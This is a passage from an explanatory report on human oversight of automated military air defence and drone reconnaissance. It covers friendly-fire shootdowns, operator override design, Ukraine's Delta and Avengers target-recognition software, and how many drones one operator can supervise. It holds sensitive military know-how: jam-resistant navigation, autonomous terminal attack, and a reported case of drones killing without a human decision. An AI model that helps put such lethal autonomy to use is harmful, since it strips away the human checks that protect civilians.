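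The evidence for the Army is stronger. Its guidance came out the year before the shootdowns, and British and American investigators both criticised its training. The Navy manual dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes fired, so it may reflect lessons from the disaster and can't show how the crew had trained. It also told sailors to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and it sent no correct IFF reply. A crew that followed this rule in Kuwait would have fired at the Tornado too.

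Certification explains less than training or doctrine. Patriot crews were certified, but Hawley complains that certification tested drills rather than judgement. Kahn and colleagues do not compare what the two services required people to demonstrate to qualify. If the Navy also tested mainly procedures, having more qualified people around the display would not necessarily have produced better judgement.

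The Navy ship Vincennes killed 290 people when it shot down an airliner, while the Patriot shootdowns killed three. Kahn and colleagues accept that the Navy's preference for human decisions did not prevent the disaster. But the two approaches can't be ranked by death toll, because there are few cases and an airliner carries far more people than a fighter. The crews also faced different threats and had different amounts of time. To find out which service made fewer mistakes, researchers would need to know how many false tracks each service's crews caught, and neither study gives those figures.

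Ding objects that the comparison starts too late, after the military has bought the system. Contractors fixed the specifications for both systems early, and operators tried the results when major changes had become too expensive. Problems with Patriot's IFF had surfaced in exercises before the war. Testers had also found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, yet nobody had corrected the fault or included it in operators' training, so both design and training failed. Hawley also blames the development process, so the two explanations mostly complement each other.

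### What changed after 2003

The Air Force, which controls Patriot's operations, responded first. After the F/A-18's loss, it barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence, and they did not fire again in that war. This prevented further mistakes. It would also have left too little time to stop many ballistic missiles, but by luck there were no more to stop. The Air Force still held authority over Patriot firing when Hawley wrote in 2017.

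The Army later required crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles manually. Brookings reports that crews may still use the automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and usually do. The manual requirement therefore protects an aircraft only if the computer classifies it as an aircraft. The computer had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18's false track a ballistic missile, so the requirement by itself would not have protected either aircraft.

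Army instructors also began to use false alarms like those of 2003 in training and to teach trainees how to question the computer's label. Hawley welcomed this but found that courses were not much longer and that operators still moved to other jobs before becoming proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews still made similar mistakes, particularly when events departed from the script. The RAF's commander recommended that the Tornado have a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and that crews check each aircraft's IFF after take-off.

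Some officers worry more about too much human control. In *Trust in the Machine* (2019), Montgomery, a US Navy commander, imagines a destroyer in the South China Sea with Aegis set to require permission before it fires, a standard peacetime precaution. Supersonic missiles sink the ship before its crew can respond. A real crew with five seconds left would also have no time to investigate a track.

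### The USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, mistook two US Navy F/A-18s for cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement then attacking ships in the Red Sea. The jets were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The cruiser's first missile destroyed one jet after its two crew members had ejected, and a second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet.

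TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* summarises the inquiry that the Navy released in December 2025. The ship's IFF had failed repeatedly, and so had Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions. The sailors on watch did not know the IFF was down. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that they believed all friendly aircraft had already landed and that the two jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly".

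A crew that doesn't know about an IFF fault will treat silence as far stronger evidence that an aircraft is hostile than it is. Suppose a ship is tracking 90 friendly aircraft and ten hostile ones. If IFF works for 99% of the friendly aircraft, only about one of them stays silent, so roughly nine in ten silent tracks are hostile. If it works for only 70% of them, 27 stay silent, and only about a quarter of the silent tracks are hostile.

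The Gettysburg case complicates the contrast between the services, because a Navy crew relied on equipment that had failed. Investigators still judged the captain's decision to fire wrong given all the information available, and the Navy removed him from command. The investigators also blamed the cruiser's lack of practice with the carrier's group. It was in charge of the group's air defence but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it. The group's watch officer tried to stop the firing almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. Both missiles had left within about a minute, so a prompt order might at best have prevented the second launch.

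The Navy also found the IFF software problem on other ships. It has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives, so it is treating the shootdown as a failure of both equipment and preparation.

Friendly fire has continued in 2026. Three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March, and all six crew members survived. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* attributes the loss to Kuwaiti friendly fire. *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026) reports that another US aircraft shot down an F-16 on 4 December through what the military called "incorrect targeting". These early accounts do not establish whether automated identification played a part.

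## Overriding pattern recognition on a reconnaissance drone

Unlike the Patriot crew in Kuwait, the operator of a reconnaissance drone can usually take another look by zooming in the camera or circling the aircraft back. This helps only if video reaches the operator and commands reach the drone, and in Ukraine jamming often interferes with both.

### One flight from planning to landing

*HADRON* (Casado Fauli, Malizia and colleagues, 2024) describes a Belgian defence project that would let soldiers with little training run a drone reconnaissance flight, for example to find out whether enemy vehicles are gathering in a village. The paper sets out planned functions and reports no trials.

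Before take-off, the operator marks the area on a tablet, plots the route as waypoints, and sets the object types and alert rules. They also choose what the drone will do if it loses radio contact, because nobody can change that setting once contact is lost.

During flight, software marks objects in the drone's video. HADRON's designers want it to find and track people and vehicles, and to label each one friendly, unknown or enemy. Labeling them is harder than finding them, because vehicles on opposing sides can look alike on camera. The Russian and Ukrainian armies, for instance, both drive Soviet-designed tanks.

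When a box labelled "enemy" appears around a truck, the operator zooms in and compares the truck's position with the known positions of friendly units. If it is a farmer's truck, they reject the detection. If they can't tell, they change the label to "unknown" and send the drone to view it from the other side. After the drone lands, someone can search the recording for vehicles the software missed.

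HADRON would also let soldiers on foot control the drone by voice and hear its detections through a headset. This would leave their hands free, but a soldier who heard "enemy vehicle, 300 metres north" couldn't check the label without looking at a screen, though they could still send the drone elsewhere.

### Five kinds of override

The operator can reject the software's output in several ways, which differ in how much they change and what the equipment must support.

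| Override | What it changes | What the display must show | What must reach the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss one detection | That box | The object, in enough detail to recognise it | Usually nothing |
| Correct a label | The record that other people use | The object, and a menu that includes the right label | Usually nothing |
| Change the threshold | Which boxes appear from then on | The current setting, and ideally the boxes just below it | A command, if the detector runs on board |
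| Switch recognition off | All boxes | A clear sign that recognition is off | A command, if the detector runs on board |
| Take manual control | The camera's direction or the flight path | Live video with little delay, plus position and battery level | A continuous stream of commands |

An operator can dismiss a detection box quickly, but correcting its label is more useful if other units rely on the record. Changing the confidence threshold affects every later detection and involves the same trade-off between misses and false alarms that Maven's analysts faced. If an operator switches recognition off, the screen needs to show this clearly, or the next person on shift may take the lack of boxes to mean that the area is empty.

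Manual control depends most on the radio link. If video takes half a second to arrive, a drone flying at 15 metres a second is 7.5 metres beyond the place shown on the screen. Taking control of the aircraft doesn't necessarily stop the recognition software. An operator can fly by hand while the detector keeps marking objects, or switch the detector off while the autopilot follows the route.

If the detector runs in the ground station, the operator can adjust it or switch it off without contacting the drone, but it finds nothing new once the video stops. A detector on board the drone can keep working without the radio link, but the operator can't change its settings until contact returns.

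### When the link fails

Commands travel up to the drone while video and status reports travel down, and interference can stop one without the other. An operator who loses only the video can order the drone home but can't check what it has found. If only the commands fail, the operator may see that a detection is wrong and correct the record, but can't move the camera for a better view. A weak link can also deliver a label and coordinates without the picture, because a short message needs far less capacity than video.

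When contact fails completely, the drone follows the routine the crew chose before take-off. Depending on the model, it may circle and wait, land, fly back to the launch point, or finish its route and return with its recording. Flying back is difficult if a jammer has also blocked satellite navigation. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 think-tank study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, describes some remedies. The Vector reconnaissance drone looks for a clear frequency when a jammer blocks the one it is using. ZIR, a kit for strike drones, navigates by camera, and its makers tested it on a three-mile flight that returned to its starting point without GPS. Unlike Vector, the older X2 drone from the American firm Skydio used fixed frequencies, and Russian jamming repeatedly cut its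 communications.

A wrong label on a pure reconnaissance flight does little harm while the drone is out of contact, since nobody acts on it until the drone reconnects or lands. But the delay may also make a correct detection of a rocket launcher worthless an hour later.

### A harpoon, some children and a convoy

In *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance*, Anneken, Burkart and colleagues (2025) imagine in detail how an operator might check and override such software. They work for Hensoldt, a German maker of military sensors, and the Fraunhofer research institute IOSB. Their three cases are design scenarios, not trials with soldiers.

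In the first scenario, a submarine's periscope camera finds a vessel that the software can't classify as civilian or military. For this case, the team ran a real model on a photograph of a whaling ship they had picked as an example. It gave 28% to "training ship", which they treat as fairly civilian, and 20% to "patrol boat". In the scenario, the display warns the officer that the software needs help and colours the parts of the image that raised each score, including the harpoon, which raised the military score. The officer zooms in, recognises the harpoon and orders the submarine to dive to avoid a collision.

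The officer could correct this error because the software showed low confidence in its identification. If it had given "patrol boat" 90%, there would have been no low-confidence warning, and the officer would have had less reason to zoom in.

The second scenario uses an airborne sensor that monitors several square kilometres around a military camp. The software detects a group of people but can't determine whether they are playing, running or digging. The officer turns a closer camera on them and sees children at play, and the system suggests asking the local police to lead them away. The officer can also act before the system makes a recommendation, or wait longer than it advises, because a guard may have reported something by radio that isn't in the software's data.

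The third scenario takes place in a city where a river separates a demilitarised zone from friendly territory. A reconnaissance vehicle on high ground watches the city with cameras, and an AI assistant reports to the operator through a chat window. The paper gives little detail on how the operator verifies the assistant's advice, so the last column lists the checks each step would require.

| Event | The assistant's advice | What the operator would have to check |
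|---|---|---|
| An enemy armoured vehicle stops near a school | It is not an eligible target, because of the school | The vehicle's position and what the building is |
| Another vehicle, later described as a convoy, becomes more threatening | It will probably cross an area where a strike would spare civilians and protected buildings | Whether the vehicles are hostile and the prediction is plausible |
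| Something moves around the vehicle at the school | The image is too coarse, so send a drone | Whether the drone can get a better view |
| The convoy passes the chosen coordinates | It is now a valid target | Its identity and position, and whether any civilians have entered the area |
| The drone finds wounded soldiers at the school | There is no valid target | Whether the closer images support this |

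The operator approves the convoy as a target while the drone is still gathering data at the school. Running two assistants at once ensures comprehensive monitoring, according to the paper, but it divides the operator's attention when a mistake could kill people. The convoy's predicted route also needs a fresh check, because a bus could enter an empty area before the convoy does.

The paper identifies risks in the assistant's design. The assistant might rely on a hand-built model of the rules of engagement, which people can inspect but which is hard to build and extend. Alternatively, a language model could retrieve the relevant rules from documents. This is more flexible but harder to interpret, and outdated, biased or incorrect documents could lead to inappropriate advice, while irrelevant ones could overload the operator. The map could also be out of date, as the target database was at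 Minab, and the assistant could then quote the right rule but still reach the wrong answer.

Their remedy lets the operator override the software or switch it off at any point. This protects civilians when the software wrongly recommends an attack, but it also lets an operator attack the vehicle at the school against the software's advice. Commanders reportedly bypassed well-founded warnings in this way before Minab. A designer could let one person stop a strike but require two people to overrule a prohibition.

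The assistant gives no wrong advice in the city scenario, so the operator never has to overrule it. A trial would have to include wrong advice, preferably stated confidently, and measure how often operators noticed it.

### Who confirms a detection in Delta

Ukraine has used comparable tools in combat for years. Delta, its military's main battlefield software, combines drone video, satellite images and other reports on a shared map. Delta includes Vezha, which carries live video, and Avengers, which marks possible targets in that video.

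James Andreasen, a US Army warrant officer who spent six months with the American mission supporting Ukraine, describes the process in an article for the Modern War Institute. An operator watches about 30 feeds chosen from a larger pool. Avengers flags a probable vehicle in one of them. A person reviews the image, classifies the object as precisely as the evidence allows (perhaps only as a "car", or as "unknown") and publishes it to the map. The entry includes the image, the time, the coordinates and the name of the person or crew who reported it, so anyone who doubts it can message them. Intelligence analysts can correct the entry later, and authorised users see the correction on the same entry.

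At Minab, by contrast, an analyst's note about the school never reached the target database. Delta's shared entries should make that kind of failure less likely, but they also spread a wrong label quickly. Andreasen wants the US Army to buy Delta, but also says units should train for outdated tracks, conflicting classifications and decoys.

One duty officer's confirmation can be enough to launch an attack. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026) reports from a command post where frames on the video were green for Russian equipment, blue for Ukrainian forces and orange when the two were hard to tell apart. A red frame marked a Russian soldier running along a tree line. The officer logged the soldier's coordinates, a marker appeared on the map for nearby units, and within minutes three attack drones were in the air. The orange frames are useful for showing uncertainty,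 provided that people check those objects before acting. A drone pilot can also notice a mistake while the live video link is working.

Missed targets are harder to catch. CSIS found in 2025 that people still did most of the classifying and logging, while software moved the busiest videos up the queue and gave low priority to flights over fairly empty fields. This saves reviewers' attention, but a field with a well-hidden launcher can also look empty. Reviewers could check a sample of the low-priority videos to estimate how often they contain missed targets.

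### What the 70% figure measures

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's 2024 announcement, *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, counted the enemy vehicles and equipment that Avengers detected but not those it missed. *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?*, from the state-run outlet UNITED24 Media, reports a more informative claim from 2025 that Avengers could identify about 70% of the enemy equipment in video streams and detect an individual object in 2.2 seconds.

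This means the software misses about three in ten items even in the video it processes. The 70% figure doesn't measure precision, so an operator can't tell from it how many alerts will be false. In October 2025 UNITED24 Media reported that the figure referred to "unique" pieces of equipment, so the detection rate for a single pass could be lower. If a detector had a one-in-three chance of spotting a tank each time a drone passed over it, and the passes were independent, it would find about 70% of tanks after three passes. An operator relying on alerts from only one pass would miss two-thirds of the tanks.

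In August 2026, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* still gave the figure as 70%, but it now covered "all enemy targets", by day and night. Developers had still been working on night detection in October 2025. The software may have improved enough to do a harder job equally well, or the ministry may have reused an old figure.

Even the amount of video that Avengers processes is unclear. The August announcement says that it processes more than 100,000 drone streams a month. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's July announcement, *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, says that Delta carries more than 75,000 streams a day, or about 2.25 million a month. If both announcements count streams in the same way, Avengers processes fewer than one in 20 of Delta's streams.

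DroneXL (2026) points out that nobody outside the system has audited these numbers. The ministry cites an independent assessment of Delta with Vezha and Avengers, but it covered cybersecurity, not accuracy. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, supports the general picture with field interviews. It concludes that AI mainly speeds up analysis and helps drones navigate and track targets, while people keep control of lethal decisions.

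Averre (2026) reports in *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* that Ukrainian troops upload videos of their strikes to Delta, where specialists from the government's defence technology programme verify them. Troops recorded 257,264 hits in October 2026. If each video took a minute to review, about 27 people working full time could review them all. Outside reviewers are a sensible safeguard because a bonus scheme rewards units for confirmed hits. They could also use the videos to count mistaken identifications, which would be a better measure of the detector's performance than the number of hits.

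### Recognition on board and the last chance to override

Ukraine had a strong reason to put recognition on the drone itself, because many attack drones were losing their pilot's signal to jamming before they reached the target. In the usual solution, according to the Kyiv Independent, the pilot selects a target while the video still works, and the drone keeps flying towards it if the connection falters. Because the pilot has already chosen the target, the software doesn't have to decide what counts as an enemy.

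CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%, a figure based partly on what manufacturers said. Yet Andreasen found that experienced pilots often preferred to fly the final approach by hand because they hit more targets that way. These findings are compatible because automation helps most when the link is failing or the pilot is inexperienced, while a skilled pilot with clear video can notice when the software has locked on to the wrong object.

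Such errors do happen. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage of a Russian Lancet drone that locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last minute and struck a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested the technology for almost two years called the technology "raw" and said that small drones' cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. CSIS's interviewees put the average range in combat at one kilometre. The figures may reflect different models and conditions, and neither comes from an independent test.

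How much control the operator loses depends on what the drone may do without them.

| Arrangement | What the operator chooses beforehand | What they can still override after the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition in the ground station | Area, object types and threshold | Detections already on the screen |
| Recognition on a reconnaissance drone | Area, object types and threshold | Recorded detections, once the drone reconnects or lands |
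| The pilot locks a target and the drone finishes the attack | The particular object | Nothing |
| The drone searches an area and attacks what it finds | The area and the kinds of object | Nothing |

After a pilot locks the target, the period without control can be short. A drone flying at 90 kilometres an hour covers 300 metres in 12 seconds. From one kilometre, the range at which ZIR's makers say their kit can lock on, the flight takes 40 seconds, which is enough time for a civilian car to pull up beside the target.

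A drone that searches for and attacks targets by itself also removes the human check on the object. With the lenient detector in the Maven example, about four boxes in five were wrong. An analyst could dismiss them, but a drone that attacked a boxed object at random would usually hit a civilian vehicle. With the strict threshold, it would still hit one about a third of the time. Limits on the area, the hours and the kinds of object therefore have to replace the analyst's checks during the flight.

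Ukraine is moving partly in this direction. The ministry's August announcement says common uses of its models include a system that enters a designated area, detects a target autonomously and acts "in accordance with the mission logic", which could mean reporting the target or attacking it. Euromaidan Press (2026) reports that for some longer-range strikes, the operator flies the drone to a target grid, where onboard systems take over navigation and targeting. The ministry gives jamming and dense air defences as the reasons.

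Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses a claim by Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy that ten drones cut their own communications near Chasiv Yar in 2024, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some without a human decision. Kyiv has not confirmed this and officially does not field such systems. Evidence would be hard to find, because a drone that sends back no video and destroys itself may leave no record of what it identified. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Ukrainian analysts found no parts for operator control in captured Russian V2U drones. An operator could not override one of these drones in flight, even without jamming.

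Fibre-optic cable is another way to avoid jamming. A drone that unwinds a cable behind it doesn't need a radio link, so its pilot can keep watching and steering until impact, though the cable limits the range and can snag or break. Both armies adopted these drones while machine vision was still unreliable.

A cable doesn't solve the problem of speed. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told Hunder (*Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*) that AI systems could eventually become faster than the people in the loop, who would then slow decisions down.

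## One operator supervising several reconnaissance drones

An operator supervising several drones has less attention for the others when focusing on one. While the operator zooms in on a truck that one drone has marked, a second drone may reach the end of its route and a third may lose its satellite signal. In 2019 the US defence research agency DARPA reported that military drones still needed at least one operator each, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on a multi-agent AI system for engineering and operations.

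Armed forces have wanted to reverse that ratio for years. From 2008 to 2011, the NATO research group HFM-170 studied how one operator could supervise several uncrewed vehicles. The US Air Force had the same aim. In *Supervisory Presentation for Research, Information, Integration and Testing (SPRINT)*, a 2015 report for the Air Force Research Laboratory, Hughes, Rothwell and colleagues describe the crew's job as changing from flying to supervising.

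### Deriving fan-out

Fan-out, the usual measure of how many drones one person can manage, depends on neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a drone performs acceptably unattended. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it, including working out what is wrong, deciding what to do and giving the command.

Suppose each drone can search for 120 seconds before it needs a new instruction, and the operator takes 20 seconds to give one. After serving the first drone, the operator has 120 seconds before it needs attention again. That is enough time to serve six others, so the operator can handle seven altogether:

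Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 120 ÷ 20 + 1 = 7

Seven drones would keep this operator busy for the entire 140-second cycle, leaving no time for unexpected events. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. By that rule, the limit here is four drones, which would take up 57% of the cycle, while five would take up 71%.

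The formula also assumes that a drone gets attention as soon as it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell pointed out that it may have to wait, either because the operator is busy with another drone or because they haven't noticed the problem. They added this waiting time to the interaction time. If each drone waits 20 seconds, the number falls from seven to four:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1 = 120 ÷ (20 + 20) + 1 = 4

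The correction works best for problems that the operator hasn't noticed. If the operator sits idle for 20 seconds while a drone needs help, those seconds are lost. But when a drone waits in a queue, the operator is serving another drone, so the formula counts the same seconds twice. This makes the formula stricter than the workload requires, though a commander might want that if a waiting drone could fly into danger. Cummings and Mitchell meant the formula to give a cautious upper limit, not an exact prediction.

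Neglect time mixes what a drone can do with what its operator believes it can do. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, proposed a model that separates the two. If the operator in the example doesn't trust a drone alone for more than 40 seconds, they will return to it every 40 seconds, and fan-out drops to three even though the drones are as good as before. An operator who trusts the drones for too long will leave them unattended while they perform badly. Improving the drones therefore raises fan-out only if operators learn how far they can rely on them. In a study to validate the new model, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated fan-out.

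The display also affects interaction time. *FleetScape* (2026), which proposes a mixed-reality map table for supervising drones, notes that many existing control stations divide the information between separate camera feeds, status panels and flat maps. Before giving a command, the operator has to work out which way the drone is facing and how its picture fits the map, and has to do this again every time they switch drones.

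### An experiment with four drones

Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting times in an experiment with 12 people, nine of whom were serving officers or officer cadets. None had operated drones in service. Each participant supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones took off with their routes and targets already planned, and the participants rerouted them when threats appeared and answered questions from a simulated commander. Each participant did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required replanning and one with 13.

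The participants were divided into four groups of three, and each group had a different version of the software.

| Version | How the software helped |
|---|---|
| Manual | Listed each drone's schedule and next expected action in a table |
| Passive | Showed the schedule as a coloured timeline |
| Active | Added warnings of busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them |
| Superactive | Used the timeline, and armed and fired weapons automatically unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds |

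Most of the waiting happened because participants had not noticed that a drone needed their input. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits in a queue. Some participants forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling, while others let a drone fly into a threat area.

When Cummings and Mitchell included the waits in the formula, predicted capacity in the busier sessions fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the version of the automation. It fell by 36% even with the superactive version, which did the routine work and left the operator on the loop. These operators had less to do, but they still had to notice when the plan no longer suited the situation.

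The active version caused the most problems. Following a suggestion removed one clash in the schedule but sometimes created another, and participants became absorbed in perfecting the schedule while drones waited for help. Only three people used each version, so the ranking could change in a larger trial. But the risk of distraction is plausible, because a planning aid that keeps suggesting improvements can occupy an operator indefinitely.

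A reconnaissance operator would have to judge what the drones had found, but would not have to arm or fire anything. The experiment did not include checking detections, so its figures don't measure how much that work would reduce fan-out.

### Control by plays

An operator can save interaction time by giving one order to several drones. In a method called control by plays, the operator calls up a named routine and adjusts its parameters, much as a team captain calls a rehearsed move. A play called "escort convoy" might send one drone ahead along the road, send a second to scout another route and keep a third above the vehicles. The operator selects the convoy, sets how far ahead the first drone flies and chooses which drone may leave to investigate a traffic jam. The software then plans each drone's flight path.

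If the operator needs 20 seconds to instruct each drone separately but 30 seconds to set up a play for all three, the play halves the time. This works only if someone has already prepared a play that fits the situation. If a bridge is down and no play covers the detour, the operator has to direct the drones individually, so fan-out falls just as the mission becomes harder.

A play also needs limits that hold while the drones carry it out. Hughes and colleagues describe an Air Force tool, designed around convoy escort, for writing such limits in English. An operator might require that at least one drone always watches the road ahead. The tool converts the sentence into temporal logic, a mathematical language for stating what must always, eventually or never happen. A program called a model checker then searches a simplified model of the mission for any sequence of events that would break the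 rule. If two drones would have to refuel at the same time, leaving the road unwatched, the checker can find this problem before take-off.

This is a much stronger check than an operator could make by looking at three routes on a map. But it covers only the rules someone wrote down, and it depends on the model matching the real drones. If the model leaves out strong headwinds, the checker won't predict that a drone will run out of power early.

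Language models could remove the need to prepare every routine in advance. In *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), a software agent at the ground station turns an instruction into code that plans a mission for up to five drones. A separate agent for each drone verifies suspected incidents. The paper reports 255 simulated missions and gives a simple rule for predicting how long a mission will take, which an operator could use to decide how many drones to send. Operators who have rehearsed a fixed routine know what the drones should do next, but the tests involved no human participants, so they can't show whether an operator would spot a mistake in a generated plan.

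### Showing the reasons behind a plan

A planning agent can also recommend which plan to use, and the operator must judge whether the recommendation is sound. A designer could show the plan alone, with the agent's reasons, or with both its reasons and its level of uncertainty. Each addition gives the operator more evidence but more to read.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) compared three levels of agent transparency. Participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles through eight missions at each level. For every mission, the agent offered a preferred plan and an alternative. Outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's intent, made its advice wrong in three of the eight.

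The agent's recommendations were right in five missions out of eight. As the agent revealed more, participants performed better, trusted it more and found it easier to use, and neither their workload nor their response time increased. The improvement in performance suggests that they became better at telling good plans from bad, since simply accepting more recommendations would also have meant accepting more wrong ones.

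The agent also made the kind of errors that an explanation can expose. If the display shows "shortest route" as the agent's reason, an operator who knows that the commander wants to avoid a village can see that the agent has not accounted for this. The same display would help less if a detector had mistaken a farm lorry for a rocket launcher, because it would show sensible reasons for investigating a launcher. The operator would have to look at the image to find the mistake.

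Earlier research had found that greater transparency improved performance but slowed people down and increased their workload. Other experiments suggest that the content of an explanation matters as much as the amount. Seeing an agent's reasoning made operators less complacent, but adding details that made the situation ambiguous had the opposite effect. Delays also matter more when one operator supervises several drones. If reading the reasons adds ten seconds to each 20-second interaction, fan-out in the original example drops from seven to five.

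### Moving tasks between analyst and machine

Another approach is to change the person's workload during a shift. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Dynamically Managing Task Allocation Between Humans and Machines in Surveillance Operations* describes the Autonomous Manager, software that Mary Frame and Alan Boydstun of the Wright State Research Institute developed for the Air Force Research Laboratory. It is meant for analysts who handle several surveillance feeds at once.

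The software tracks how well an analyst is performing each task, along with physiological signs of workload, and uses both to divide tasks between the analyst and automation. An overloaded analyst might stop typing radio messages into a chat window and leave that to speech-recognition software. When the workload drops, the analyst can take the task back. Using both measures makes sense because an analyst can be under heavy strain before making any mistakes, or can make mistakes out of boredom.

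Frame and Boydstun tested the decision rules in simulation, which let them try many more situations than they could have with human subjects. The results depend on how closely the simulated analyst resembles a real one. A fast pulse might mean someone is overloaded, or that they have just found what they were looking for. Analysts also need time to catch up when a task returns to them. Cummings and Mitchell thought this delay deserved more study, but could not separate it from the rest of the interaction time.

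The Autonomous Manager also decides which tasks to give the machine, a decision that Sheridan assigned to the supervisor. If it passed video searches to a detector during a snowstorm, an overloaded analyst might not realise that the detector was performing badly. To stay in control, analysts would need to see each transfer and be able to refuse it.

### From two drones to a hundred

Estimates of how many vehicles one person can supervise vary widely. *GURU* cites field studies for DARPA, published in 2023, in which one person supervised 100 robots of different types, although the person's measured workload repeatedly rose above the threshold for overload. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) cites research on demanding control tasks in which operators worked effectively with two drones, but even experienced operators had difficulty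 with three.

These operators were doing different jobs. An operator who sends 20 cooperating robots to search a street can give one order and let the robots divide up the buildings, while an operator who steers each camera has to repeat the work for every drone. The fan-out formula describes the second case better because it treats the vehicles as independent and assumes that each needs its own share of the operator's time.

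Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested only how well people monitor a group of drones whose size changes. They recruited 34 people online and showed them seven-second clips of four to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and participants reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

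After a small increase in the number of drones, participants rated their workload the same as, or lower than, when the number had stayed constant. After a small decrease, they generally rated it the same or higher. Hunt and colleagues suggest that people adapt to a gradual increase and remain strained for a while after the load drops. A simpler possibility is that participants started from their previous rating and adjusted it too little, which would produce the same pattern without any lasting strain.

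Accuracy barely changed after small changes in the number. But when the number rose by eight or more, participants tended to do worse than when it stayed constant, and when it fell by that much, they tended to do better. A unit might therefore avoid giving an operator a colleague's eight drones at once, but this is weak evidence about trained crews on long shifts. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could often flag a missing drone, and they expect operators to spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

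### Flying the drones or checking their reports

Barr and colleagues' experiment comes closer to reconnaissance work because the operator has to check what the drones find. In their simulation, drones search a disaster area for victims. The software assigns each drone a section to fly back and forth over, and a detector examines the images. The team required a person to approve each suspected victim because the detector made many mistakes in preliminary tests. Earlier research had found that detectors with excellent benchmark results mistook branches and rocks for people in real conditions.

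The operator sets two thresholds. If a detection's confidence score exceeds the higher one, the drone stops and waits for the operator. If the score exceeds only the lower one, the drone scans the object further by itself, and the operator, if free, has a limited time to look at the image. The drone dismisses the detection unless further scanning raises the score above the higher threshold. The drone can therefore check weak detections without taking up the operator's time, but it will also dismiss a real victim whose score stays low.

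A detection that stops a drone ends its neglect time, even if the drone is flying perfectly. Suppose the drones in the fan-out example can still fly unattended for 120 seconds, but the detector stops each one after an average of 30 seconds, and the operator needs 20 seconds to judge the image. Fan-out falls from seven to 2.5, so the operator can supervise only two drones. A detector with fewer false alarms would raise fan-out, but a better autopilot would not.

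Alerts can also distract operators from other information. In an early version of the system, drone alerts and advice from a software agent appeared in separate tabs. Operators felt pressure to answer the many alerts and often missed important advice, so the team put both in one list, in different colours. The agent learned from a few recorded human missions and simulated variations of them. It predicts the long-term effects of possible actions, such as changing a drone's altitude, and recommends the best ones. Operators with the agent performed significantly better than those in the comparison conditions. The agent can help operators use their time well, but they still have to assess the suspected victims themselves.

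The invented Maven example gives a rough idea of how much checking could limit a reconnaissance unit. Suppose the drones fly themselves, each one films the same mix of 10,000 vehicles a day, including 50 military ones, and an analyst has eight hours to check the boxes at 20 seconds each.

| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Checking time per drone | 81 minutes | 18 minutes |
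| Drones whose boxes one analyst can check | 5 | 26 |
| Military vehicles marked across those drones | 225 | 910 |
| Military vehicles missed across those drones | 25 | 390 |

With the strict threshold, the analyst can supervise more than five times as many drones and find about four times as many military vehicles, provided the drones search different areas. This would suit a commander who wants to know roughly where an enemy's forces are across a region. Fewer drones with the lenient threshold would be better for a small area where missing a vehicle could get people killed.

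In routine reconnaissance, checking reports probably limits the number of drones one operator can supervise more than flying does. Software can already follow a search pattern and divide an area among several drones. Delta's operators in Ukraine, for instance, don't fly the drones whose feeds they watch, but they still have to review what the software flags. No published experiment seems to have measured both jobs with trained military crews and current detectors, so the exact balance is uncertain.

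Flying again limits how many drones one operator can supervise when several need help at once. The fan-out formula assumes that they need help one after another, but a jammer or a storm can affect all seven together. If the operator needs 20 seconds for each, the last drone waits two minutes, during which it would travel 1.8 kilometres at 15 metres a second. DARPA's CODE programme tried to reduce dependence on the operator by having aircraft cooperate under a single mission commander, and *GURU* reports that the programme's trials included flights without communications or GPS. When communications were lost, the aircraft could continue the mission themselves, but the commander could not check a detection until contact returned.

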